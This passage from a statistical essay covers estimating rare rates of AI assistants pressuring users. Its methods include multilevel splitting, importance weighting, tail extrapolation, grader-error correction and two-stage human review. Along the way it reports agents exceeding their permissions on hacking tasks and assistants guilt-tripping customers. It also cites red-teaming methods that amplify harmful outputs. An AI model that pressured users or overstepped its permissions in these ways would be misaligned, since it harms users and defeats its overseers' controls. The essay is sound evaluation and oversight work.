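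A better interval can't make up for what the low-risk sample leaves unknown. If all 1,677 conversations in that sample are harmless, the exact 95% upper bound on the low-risk violation rate is still 0.18%. Low-risk conversations make up 99% of the month, so they could contain over 1,700 violations, nearly nine times the actual number. Sampling by risk greatly improves the estimate, but an auditor who needs a guaranteed upper limit still has to read a great many conversations that look harmless.

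## Estimating rates too low for sampling to find a violation

Suppose the developer releases a new version of the assistant that breaks the norm against pressure in one conversation in 10,000. The panel reads 3,000 random conversations and finds no violations, which would happen 74% of the time. The 3/n bound is then 0.1%, ten times the true rate. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the panel would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding a violation.

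Researchers have tried to estimate lower rates while reading fewer conversations by approaching the rare violation in stages, by provoking violations and reweighting the results to match normal use, and by extrapolating from the riskiest cases they can observe. All these methods require graders to give more than a yes or no, and all depend on the cases that graders find hardest. The graders agreed on only four of the 110 conversations that anyone flagged in the earlier set of 10,000.

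### Approaching the violation in stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one very small probability with several larger ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) traces the idea to Kahn and Harris in 1951. The method could work for the norm against pressure.

1. Choose a severity score from 0 (no pressure) to 10, and a grader, probably a model, to assign it.
2. Generate 1,000 conversations and count those that reach a score of 3. Suppose 50 do, or 5%.
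3. Restart those 50 from the point where they reached 3, with fresh random choices, until there are 1,000 continuations. Suppose 5% of these reach a score of 6.
4. Restart from the conversations that reached 6, and have the panel judge 1,000 continuations. Suppose it finds 40 violations, or 4%.

The estimated violation rate is the product:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0001.

If all the results were independent, the standard error would be about 25% of the estimate. A simple random sample would need about 160,000 conversations to achieve the same precision. The actual standard error is larger because continuations of the same conversation resemble one another.

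The auditor must be able to generate new cases at each level, as *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) points out. Real users won't replay a conversation from its tenth message, so a model has to play the user, and the estimated violation rate is therefore for simulated users. With only recorded conversations, the auditor can only select those with high scores, which is the risk-based sampling described in the previous section.

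The auditor can't get the levels from yes-or-no verdicts. Nearly 99% of the earlier conversations got no flags, and the auditor can't tell from five noes which of two harmless conversations came closer to pressure. The 60 exemplars also have only yes-or-no labels, so the graders would first have to rank them by severity. Only the order matters. A strict scorer and a lenient one would put different conversations above 3, but the product would be the same on average if the same scorer scored every conversation, the panel judged the last stage, and every violation passed through both levels.

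That last condition is the weak point. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes the intermediate levels as gateways to the rare event. Suppose 30 of the month's 100 violations are guilt-tripping, which the scorer doesn't detect and always scores below 3, so the estimate misses them. The first two rates hardly change, the last falls from 4% to 2.8%, and their product falls from 0.01% to 0.007%. Ordinary misranking near the levels also lowers the estimate, by 19% if each of the two levels wrongly excludes a tenth of the remaining violations.

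A score can also select the wrong responses. If it measures how urgent the assistant sounds, the last stage will be full of honest warnings about real deadlines. The panel can reject those, but it can't recover the polite forms of pressure that scored too low to reach that stage. An auditor who skipped the panel and counted every score above 8 as a violation would include the honest warnings in the rate.

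The condition matters most when the last stage contains no violations. The panel's 3/n bound for that stage would be 0.3%, and multiplying it by the two earlier rates gives 0.00075%, less than a hundredth of the bound from 3,000 random conversations. Nearly all of that improvement depends on the assumption that no violation scores below 3. Checking that assumption would again require reading very many low-scoring conversations.

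Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. To restart, they slightly altered the random numbers that generate a prompt and kept the change if the answer was still long or repetitive enough. In four comparisons, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Code measured both length and repetition, so the score itself determined whether an answer was a violation.

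Even so, they warn that tied scores can bias the result. Suppose an auditor means to keep the top 5% of conversations at each stage, but at one stage ties put 8% at or above the cut-off. Counting that stage as 5% makes the product 37.5% too low. Graders who use whole numbers from 0 to 10 will produce many ties, so the auditor should use the share that reached the cut-off.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, applied splitting to a violation that a model judges. An attacking model tried to get harmful answers from a Llama model, and a second model judged whether it had succeeded. The severity score came from the judge's internal activations. Since a high score was not quite the same as a violation, they used the correction

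violation rate = share with a high score × precision / sensitivity,

where precision is the share of high-scoring cases that the judge calls violations. If 0.02% of conversations score high, precision is 40% and sensitivity is 80%, the violation rate is 0.01%. The panel can measure precision by reading high-scoring conversations, but to measure sensitivity it needs a representative set of violations, which is just what an auditor who has found none doesn't have.

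The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. For a different style of attack, the error was 2.9% after recalibration and about 42% without it. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers did not try the method on attacks that rarely work. The attacks they used succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and they got low overall rates by multiplying by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000.

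Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. An auditor who wants to show that violations are rare instead needs a guarantee that the estimate is not far too low.

Disagreement between graders affects the last stage most. If two of the five graders flag another 40 of the 1,000 final conversations, a slightly broader reading of "pressure" would double the last rate and therefore the whole estimate. Splitting does at least give the panel many borderline conversations to discuss, whereas a random sample would contain hardly any.

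### Provoking violations and weighting them back

An auditor can also write scenarios that invite pressure, such as a hesitant customer talking to an assistant with a sales target. Suppose the assistant pressures the customer in 5% of 1,000 such scenarios. If violations never happen elsewhere, the deployment rate is 0.01% when similar situations make up 0.2% of real conversations and 0.1% when they make up 2%.

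Importance weights would solve this problem if the auditor knew them. Each weight is a conversation's share of real use divided by its probability of being drawn. The auditor knows both for recorded conversations, but only the probability of being drawn for invented ones. Graders would have to judge how typical each invented scenario is as well as whether the assistant broke the norm, and they may be worse at judging how typical it is.

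For this reason, Eshra and colleagues do not claim a deployment rate. They generated prompts from the vocabulary of a small language model, and switching to a different small model lowered one estimate of the rate of repetitive answers from 5.0% to 0.09% for the same target model.

Small changes in wording can matter as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a model reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated probability of about one in a million of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4. The most effective of 25 rewordings raised that to 19%. So even an invented scenario that looks realistic to a grader may have a very different violation rate from the real conversations it imitates.

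One solution is to start from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A model grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations were sampled at random, the results did not need to be weighted.

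After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic. Forecasts based on recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those based on a public collection from 2023 and 2024 by a factor of 2.44. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real service.

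This removes the problem of unknown weights, but rare failures are still hard to find. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of a million, and they leave oversampling risky cases to future work. They also simulated only one reply at a time. Simulating more turns made little difference in their early tests, but it might matter for a norm that an assistant can break by bringing up the same purchase six times.

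Angell and colleagues kept the user's request fixed and changed the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the altered one. Anyone with access to both models can calculate these weights exactly.

This method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Model judges scored the answers for harmfulness, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination, and the researchers set cut-offs on those scores. But each estimate covers a single request, so an auditor who wants the rate for a month still has to average over real conversations. The researchers leave that step to future work for ordinary requests.

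Altering the model can also change which violations it produces. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, made coding errors common by reversing the effect of safety training. Weighting worked best when the error took a single form. When it could take several, the altered model didn't always reproduce them all, and the weighted estimates were sometimes far off. In those cases it was safer to measure how quickly the failure rate changed as they altered the model, and extrapolate back to the normal one. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, at rates down to about one in 100,000. A fixed program identified the errors, but no such program exists for pressure, which takes many forms.

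Grader disagreement could severely distort a weighted estimate. Suppose the altered assistant produces 100 blatant violations in 1,000 conversations, each with a weight of 0.001, which gives an estimated rate of 0.01%. If the graders also flag one borderline conversation that the normal assistant would produce half as often as the altered one, its weight of 0.5 adds 0.05 percentage points. The violations that graders agree on are likely to be ones the normal assistant almost never produces, so a few disputed cases could easily dominate the estimate.

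### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each request's elicitation probability, the probability p that a fresh answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then asked how large p would be for the riskiest request in a much bigger set. They converted p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

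log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of requests with a score of at least ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

Suppose that one request in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p by two-thirds. Extending the line gives a p of at least 4.6% for one request in 10,000, and at least 13% for one in 100,000.

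To test the method, the researchers generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. Forecasts of how many requests would exceed a given p were better, typically off by a factor of six or seven. Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad answer among many requests were off by a factor of about 20, even when based on 1,000 requests.

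No human or model graded any of these answers. The researchers usually calculated the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, and for misaligned actions they used the model's choice between two given options. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword, and the forecast of the highest p was off by a factor of only about 1.5. All the forecasts assumed that future requests would resemble those tested, and none covered a set more than about a thousand times as large as the tested one.

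If graders rather than keywords identified violations, false flags would distort the line. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless answers. The two observed values of p in the example rise from 0.1% and 1% to about 0.3% and 1.2%. Because the smaller value rises proportionally more, the line predicts slower growth, and the false flags make the assistant look safer by lowering the forecast for one request in 100,000 from 13% to 8%.

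An auditor could instead extrapolate from the panel's severity scores, but then the distances between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose 1% of conversations score at least 4 and 0.1% score at least 6. A straight line through these rates on a logarithmic scale predicts that 0.01% score at least 8, which is the forecast violation rate if the panel sets the threshold for a violation at 8. If half the graders would set it at 7 and half at 9, the forecast ranges from 0.003% to 0.03%, and the auditor has no observed violations to show which figure is right.

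Angell and colleagues later applied this kind of forecast to behaviour judged by a model. They estimated p for 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests and used 30% of them to predict the highest values in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the group they predicted was little more than twice as large as the group they used. The split also seems to have put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which would make the task much easier than predicting the response to new requests.

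### Evidence for judged norms

Much of the research on very low rates concerns behaviour that code can check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion that a model will produce a particular next token (a word or part of one). Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also studied outputs that need no grader, using small models and a precisely specified input distribution. They found that searching for inputs that produce the rare output, and weighting them, worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values.

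The evidence for judged norms comes from Wang, Williams, Angell and their colleagues, who all used model judges. In their main comparisons, the same judge produced both the estimate and the figure they checked it against. If the judge misses guilt-tripping, the two figures can match exactly and both be too low. The results therefore support the sampling and weighting methods, but they don't show that a panel of people would find the same rate.

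For the new version of the assistant, the auditor could report an upper bound of 0.1% from the random sample and, separately, an estimate of 0.01% from simulated conversations. The estimate assumes that the severity score captures every kind of pressure.

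## Correcting the rate for grader errors

Suppose the auditor has a second model grader read every conversation from the month. It catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations, so it flags 5,895 conversations, nearly six times the number of violations. If the auditor knew both error rates exactly, they could calculate the violation rate from the number of flags. In practice the auditor has to estimate the error rates, and when violations are rare, the uncertainty in those estimates can be larger than the violation rate.

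### From flags to violations

Let θ be the true violation rate, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. A share θ of all conversations are violations, and the grader flags a share s of those. The remaining 1 − θ are harmless, and the grader flags a share f of those. The apparent rate p is therefore

p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999, or about 0.59%. Of the 5,895 flags, 900 (about 15%) are correct and 4,995 are false.

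Collecting the terms with θ gives p − f = θ(s − f), and so

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator removes the false flags, and the denominator scales up the remainder to account for missed violations. Subtracting f from the whole apparent rate removes slightly too much, because only harmless conversations can produce false flags. The −f in the denominator corrects for this. In the example, (0.005895 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

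The formula requires a grader that is more likely to flag a violation than a harmless conversation. If s and f are equal, the flags contain no information about violations, and the formula divides by zero.

The apparent rate is too high when the true rate θ is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low when θ is above it. At that value, which is about 4.8% for this grader, false flags and missed violations cancel.

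### Why false positives matter most

The table shows what happens to the corrected rate if the apparent rate is 0.59% and the auditor is slightly wrong about the grader.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 0.5% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 0.6% | −0.01% |

If one conversation in 1,000 breaks the norm, the corrected rate depends much more on the graders' false positive rate than on their sensitivity, because the false positive rate applies to the other 999 conversations. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate doubles the result or makes it negative, while an error of ten percentage points in sensitivity changes it by about a tenth.

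Suppose the auditor takes 2,000 conversations that the panel has judged harmless, and the grader flags ten of them. The estimate of f is 0.5%, which is the true value, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%. With f at 0.24%, the corrected rate is 0.39%. With f at 0.92%, the corrected rate is negative, so the lower limit is zero. The month could therefore contain between zero and about 3,900 violations, even though the model has graded every conversation. If 30% of conversations were violations, the same uncertainty about f would put the corrected rate between 29.7% and 30.2%.

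More calibration data improves the estimate only slowly. To estimate the violation rate to within 20%, the auditor would need about 600,000 conversations that the panel had judged harmless. The panel could get the same precision without the model by reading about 100,000 random conversations.

It takes much less work to have the panel check a random sample of the flags. If the panel reads 500 of the 5,895 flags and confirms about 15% of them, the auditor knows that f is between roughly 0.48% and 0.52%, and that the corrected rate is between 0.08% and 0.12%, provided the sensitivity is 90%. Checking flags can't confirm the sensitivity, and if it were 60%, the same 900 or so true flags would imply a violation rate of 0.15%. Prediction-powered estimators, which the next section covers, combine model and panel verdicts more generally.

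### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Early in the coronavirus pandemic, uncertainty about a false positive rate led to a public dispute. In April 2020, a Stanford team tested about 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, in a survey later published as *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021). Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for differences in sex, ethnicity and zip code between the sample and the county, the team reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. If so, the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

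In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) traced the problem to how little the team knew about its test's accuracy. Two of the 401 samples known to be negative had tested positive, as had 103 of the 122 known to be positive. Putting these figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an infection rate of about 1.2% in the sample, before any adjustment for who took part.

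But two errors in 401 known negatives are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.8%. At that rate, a survey of 3,330 people who had never been infected would produce about 60 positive tests, more than the 50 that the team found. The 401 known negatives also contributed over two and a half times as much variance to the corrected rate as the survey did, so testing more known negatives would have helped more than testing more residents.

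Gelman and Carpenter used a Bayesian model that treats the infection rate, sensitivity and specificity as unknown and finds the combinations that fit all three sets of results. Its 95% interval for the infection rate was 0% to 1.8%. Bennett and Steyvers (2020), in *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, also estimated all three rates together and concluded that the survey had overestimated infections. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins noted that even a modest change in the assumed specificity would alter the survey's conclusions.

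The Stanford team responded with more data, pooling 13 studies of the test's specificity and 3 of its sensitivity. Gelman and Carpenter objected that these studies' results differed too much for the error rates to be constant. When they let the rates vary between studies and assumed little about how much, the interval widened to between 0% and 16%. Three sensitivity studies weren't enough to rule out that the test had missed most infections in the survey itself. Under the stronger assumption that sensitivity and specificity vary only moderately, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%.

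When a condition is rare, sensitivity matters little only if the auditor can be sure it isn't close to zero. The reanalysis showed that the data were too weak to support the team's claim about how many infections had gone unreported, but it didn't show that infections were rare.

An auditor who borrows a grader's error rates from another product or an earlier month assumes that the rates are the same in both settings, as the Stanford team did across the studies it pooled. The auditor can use several calibration sets to estimate how much the rates vary, but three are too few for a good estimate.

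### Three ways to compute an interval

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen estimator to model graders and give an interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. They start from the delta method, which approximates a complicated formula by a straight line near the estimate. It gives a variance of

Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

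where n is the number of conversations the model reads, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known non-violations and violations in the calibration sample. The sensitivity term contains θ², which is one in a million here. With 2,000 known non-violations and 100 known violations, the false positive term is over 2,700 times as large. When the model reads the whole month and the auditor wants the rate for that month only, the first term disappears.

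The bootstrap avoids the approximation. The auditor redraws the calibration sample many times at random, with replacement, recalculates the corrected rate each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results.

Lee and colleagues adopt another method, which Lang and Reiczigel proposed in 2014. It applies the delta method's formula after adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the calibration results for violations, and the same to those for non-violations. It also adds about two imaginary flags and two imaginary non-flags to the model's verdicts, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly.

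The table compares the methods for two months. In both, the model reads every conversation and catches 90 of 100 known violations.

| Method | 0.59% flagged; ten false flags in 2,000 non-violations | 0.12% flagged; no false flags in 2,000 non-violations |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0% to 0.45% | 0.12% to 0.14% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0.42% | 0.13% to 0.14% |
| Lang–Reiczigel | 0% to 0.41% | 0% to 0.19% |

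The methods nearly agree when there are ten false flags. When there are none, the delta method and the bootstrap treat the false positive rate as exactly zero; the bootstrap can't redraw an error that isn't in the sample. But a grader that wrongly flags 0.12% of harmless conversations has a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 2,000 of them, and that error rate is enough to account for every flag in that month. The Lang–Reiczigel method avoids treating the rate as exactly zero by adding an imaginary error to the sample.

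Published estimates can have the same weakness. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) had a language model look for signs of homelessness, among other things, in nearly 3,000 UK police incident logs. They reviewed 250 passages by hand, then used a bootstrap to relabel the rest based on how often they had changed each of the model's labels in that review. This lowered the estimated share of incidents with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%, with an interval of 2.1% to 4.0%.

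The correction was worth making, since any mention of someone staying in a hotel or hospital could trigger the model's label. However, the reviewers found no missed cases among the 171 passages that the model had classified as free of such signs, so the bootstrap assumed that the model never missed any. Even if those 171 had been a random sample, which they weren't, the model could have missed signs in up to 1.7% of all the passages it classified this way. Those passages make up most of the data, so the upper limit of 4.0% is probably too low.

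Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while the interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did. The simulations used true rates in steps of five percentage points, so the lowest rate above zero was 5%, which is 50 times the rate in the running example. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The corrected intervals contained the true win rates of six models 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

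Their advice on dividing the calibration budget also needs care when violations are rare. Under their rule, the auditor would collect about 38 known non-violations for each known violation, but minimising the variance directly gives about 235. The rule assumes that the apparent rate is close to the true rate, and here the apparent rate is almost six times as high. The choice of ratio makes little difference to the interval, because almost all of the sample is non-violations either way.

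### Negative estimates

With a calibration sample of 2,000 known non-violations, the corrected rate in the running example is negative about 30% of the time. This happens whenever the grader wrongly flags 12 or more of them instead of the expected ten, because the estimated false positive rate then exceeds the apparent rate.

When the corrected rate is negative, the usual remedy is to report zero. That is reasonable for a single month if the auditor also reports the upper limit, since "0%" alone would suggest that the assistant never pressures anyone. But it biases the average of many separately calibrated audits upward, because chance makes some estimates too low and others too high, and only the negative ones are replaced. The auditor should therefore keep the negative values for later calculations. A Bayesian model like Gelman and Carpenter's never produces a negative rate, but its result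 can depend on the prior, as it did for the interval that reached 16%.

If the calibration sample is large and the corrected rate is still well below zero, the grader probably makes false flags less often in the month's conversations than it did in the calibration sample.

### When correction is worth the trouble

Lee and colleagues ask whether an auditor with a fixed number of human verdicts should use them to calibrate a model or to estimate the rate directly. They assume that the model can read unlimited cases and is equally accurate on positive and negative ones. With a large budget, calibrating the model gives the lower variance if

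θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²,

where q is the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time is worth calibrating if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the model would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

By the same comparison, a grader with 90% sensitivity would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one harmless conversation in 1,400. The second grader wrongly flags one in 200, which is far too many. The comparison assumes that the auditor draws the calibration sample at random, so it doesn't rule out checking a sample of the flags instead.

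An auditor who publishes the model's rate has to decide whether to correct it. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest normally publish the uncorrected rate and monitor the error rates separately. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. Below the one-tenth threshold, false flags make up less than about 10% of the measured rate, and correcting for them would add noise to a daily series.

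By this rule, the apparent rates from both model graders in the running example need correcting, since the graders' false positive rates are 71% and 85% of those apparent rates. To stay below the threshold, a grader with 90% sensitivity could wrongly flag at most one harmless conversation in 10,000.

The auditor would need about 30,000 known non-violations without a false flag to be 95% confident that a grader is this accurate. Applying the rule to the estimated false positive rate alone is risky, because a grader with no false flags in 2,000 non-violations would pass even if its real rate were 0.12%. Comparing the threshold with an upper bound on the rate seems safer.

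### A grader that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check using a language model flagged none of 100 simulated conversations. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, including some in how the agent handled carts and order confirmations.

When a check flags nothing, the apparent rate is zero and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives −f / (s − f), which is zero or negative however many defects there are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a check can't bound the true rate without independent human data. This is right for their system, because the check had caught none of 23 confirmed defects, so its sensitivity could have been zero, which rules out any bound. An auditor who already knew the sensitivity could still get a bound. With a sensitivity of 20%, the formula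 given earlier for graders who miss violations would put the upper bound at about 15% for 100 conversations with none flagged.

The model had noticed many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of those conversations failed the check. The check didn't use the model's notes or quality scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. An auditor who tested only the model could have measured a respectable sensitivity, even though the whole system would never report a defect. The test violations therefore have to go through the entire process that produces the published count.

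Zhang and colleagues also illustrate how large the correction might be when a check flags some cases. If a check flagged 10% of cases and had a sensitivity of around 20%, this would imply that between 29% and 56% of cases were really defective, depending on the false positive rate. They warn against taking this range literally. They had not measured the false positive rate, and their sensitivity was the share of recurring problems that the check caught, while the formula needs the share of defective cases. Similarly, a grader that recognises four of five kinds of pressure doesn't necessarily catch 80% of the conversations that contain pressure.

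The human reference was imperfect too. A single analyst judged the conversations that contained the 23 defects. In a separate test, two annotators read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Careful readers had evidently missed some defects, so the real sensitivity may be even lower than measured.

### Error rates from the wrong cases

Calibration samples often contain far more violations than real traffic, so an auditor who uses one to measure the share of flags that are correct can greatly overestimate that share in real traffic. If half the calibration sample were violations, 99.4% of the second grader's flags would be correct, compared with 15% in the month's traffic.

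The Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids this problem because it uses sensitivity and the false positive rate, which don't depend on how many violations the sample contains. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the share of positive cases differed between the calibration and test data. Their estimator remained unbiased, while methods that assume equal shares became biased.

However, the simulations kept the grader's error rates the same in both data sets. In practice, a balanced sample usually also differs in difficulty. If the auditor fills the harmless half with obviously harmless coding conversations, the second grader might wrongly flag only 0.1% of them. The corrected rate for the month would then be 0.54%, over five times the true rate. If the auditor instead uses near misses, such as honest warnings about real deadlines, the grader might wrongly flag 5%, and the corrected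 rate would be negative. The acceptable conversations among the 60 exemplars are likely to be near misses too, because they have to show where the boundary lies.

Planted violations can also make the grader's sensitivity look too high. If the grader catches 95% of planted violations but only 60% of real ones, the corrected rate would be about 0.06% when the true rate is 0.1%, even if the false positive rate is right.

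Sampling by risk score causes a similar error if the auditor forgets the weights. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations in the riskiest 1% of the month's conversations and 0.41% in the rest, or about 0.5% overall. Without weights, a calibration sample with equal numbers of harmless conversations from each group would give a false positive rate of 5.2%. Dobi and colleagues prevent this by drawing their validation sample from the weighted sample they use to estimate the rate, and applying the same weights. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's rate and then combining the corrected rates.

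*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of cases can matter. It tested eight models on 30 hacking tasks that an agent could complete only by exceeding its stated permissions. A script proved 227 violations in 1,440 runs by checking for a code that the agent could obtain only by breaking the rules. A model grader read the other transcripts and flagged 331 more.

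The researchers first compared this grader with five people on 100 earlier transcripts. It wrongly flagged 9 of the 26 transcripts (35%) that the majority considered acceptable, though the people had disagreed with each other on most of those 9. An expert then audited 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts from the evaluation itself, and confirmed 36 of the flags and found no violations among the unflagged transcripts.

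The grader had flagged only 27% of the transcripts it read, but flagged transcripts made up a larger share of the audit. This inflated the unweighted false positive rate, which was 14 in 64, or 22%. Weighting the audit to correct for this reduced the rate to 9.5%.

With the weighted rate, the correction lowers the estimated share of Claude Opus 4.8 runs with a violation from 30% to about 23%. With the 35% rate from the earlier transcripts, it would have removed every violation that only the grader had found for six of the eight models.

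Even the weighted rate may not suit every model. The grader flagged 9.3% of the transcripts it read from a model called Trinity, slightly less than the assumed false positive rate, so the correction treats all 16 of those flags as false. But the expert confirmed 72% of the flags in the audit, so it seems more likely that some of the 16 were correct and that the grader's false positive rate was lower for Trinity than for other models.

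Caldwell and colleagues use the uncorrected estimate as their main result and the violations proved by the script as a lower bound. They present the corrected rates as a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a conclusion depends on an assumption. The eight models rank in the same order before and after correction, but this is weak evidence that the ranking is right, because the researchers applied the same two error rates to every model. The ranking could still be wrong if the grader was more lenient towards one model's style of working.

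## Combining many model grades with few human grades

The panel estimated the number of true flags fairly well by checking a sample of the flags, but the estimated violation rate still depended on an assumed sensitivity of 90%. The auditor can drop that assumption by having the panel also read some conversations that the model did not flag.

This makes the audit a two-stage design. First, the model grades all 1,000,000 conversations, splitting them into 5,895 flagged and 994,105 unflagged. The panel then judges a random sample from each group. The auditor uses the model's grades only to sort conversations into groups, and so doesn't need to know the model's error rates.

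### Working through the two samples

Suppose the panel reads 600 flagged conversations and confirms 90 as violations. It also reads 3,000 unflagged conversations and finds none. The calculation has five steps.

1. The panel confirmed 15% of the sampled flags. Applied to all 5,895 flags, this gives about 884 violations.
2. The exact 95% interval for 90 out of 600 is 12.2% to 18.1%, or about 720 to 1,070 violations among the flags.
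3. The sample of unflagged conversations gives an estimate of zero missed violations. Its 97.5% upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/3000), or 0.123%, which allows about 1,220 missed violations among the 994,105.
4. The lower limit for the month is 720 violations among the flags and none elsewhere, or about 0.07%.
5. The upper limit is 1,070 + 1,220 = 2,290 violations, or about 0.23%.

The auditor's single best estimate is 884 violations, or 0.09%, and the interval runs from 0.07% to 0.23%.

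The lower limit is wrong only if the sample of flags was misleading, which has a chance of at most 2.5%. The upper limit has two parts, each with a 2.5% chance of being too low, so it can fail up to 5% of the time. The interval is therefore guaranteed to cover the true rate at least 92.5% of the time. To guarantee 95%, the auditor can allow each part of the upper limit a 1.25% chance of error, which raises the limit to just over 0.25%. These guarantees are cautious, because when one part is too low, the other is usually high enough to make up for it.

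In the running example, the model misses 100 violations. A sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations contains none of them 74% of the time, so the clean sample isn't surprising. If the sample had contained one, it would have counted as 332 violations and raised the estimated violation rate from 0.09% to 0.12%.

If the panel had instead read 3,600 conversations drawn at random from the whole month, it would probably have found three or four violations. With four, the exact 95% interval is 0.03% to 0.28%. The two-stage design more than doubles the lower limit but lowers the upper limit only modestly, because most of the upper limit comes from unflagged conversations.

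All this assumes that the panel's verdict is the reference verdict. If one grader read the 3,000 unflagged conversations alone, each of her false flags would add about 331 violations to the estimate. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, a master's thesis by Leipus (2026), simulated content moderation with imperfect classifiers and imperfect human reviewers. Targeted sampling greatly reduced the variance there too, but it could add bias when the classifier's error rates or thresholds were poorly suited to the true rate.

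### Why checking the flags sets no upper limit

If the panel read all 5,895 flags, it would find that exactly 900 were violations. The count of flagged violations would then have no sampling error, but the panel would know only that the month contained at least 900 violations.

Suppose the assistant committed 9,000 violations, mostly guilt-tripping, and the model flagged only the 900 that involved invented deadlines. The panel would see exactly the same flags. A sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would reveal the missed violations, because it would contain about 24 of them.

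A clean sample of that size still provides little information about the model's sensitivity. The model flagged 884 violations and may have missed up to 1,220, so it might have caught as few as 42% of all violations.

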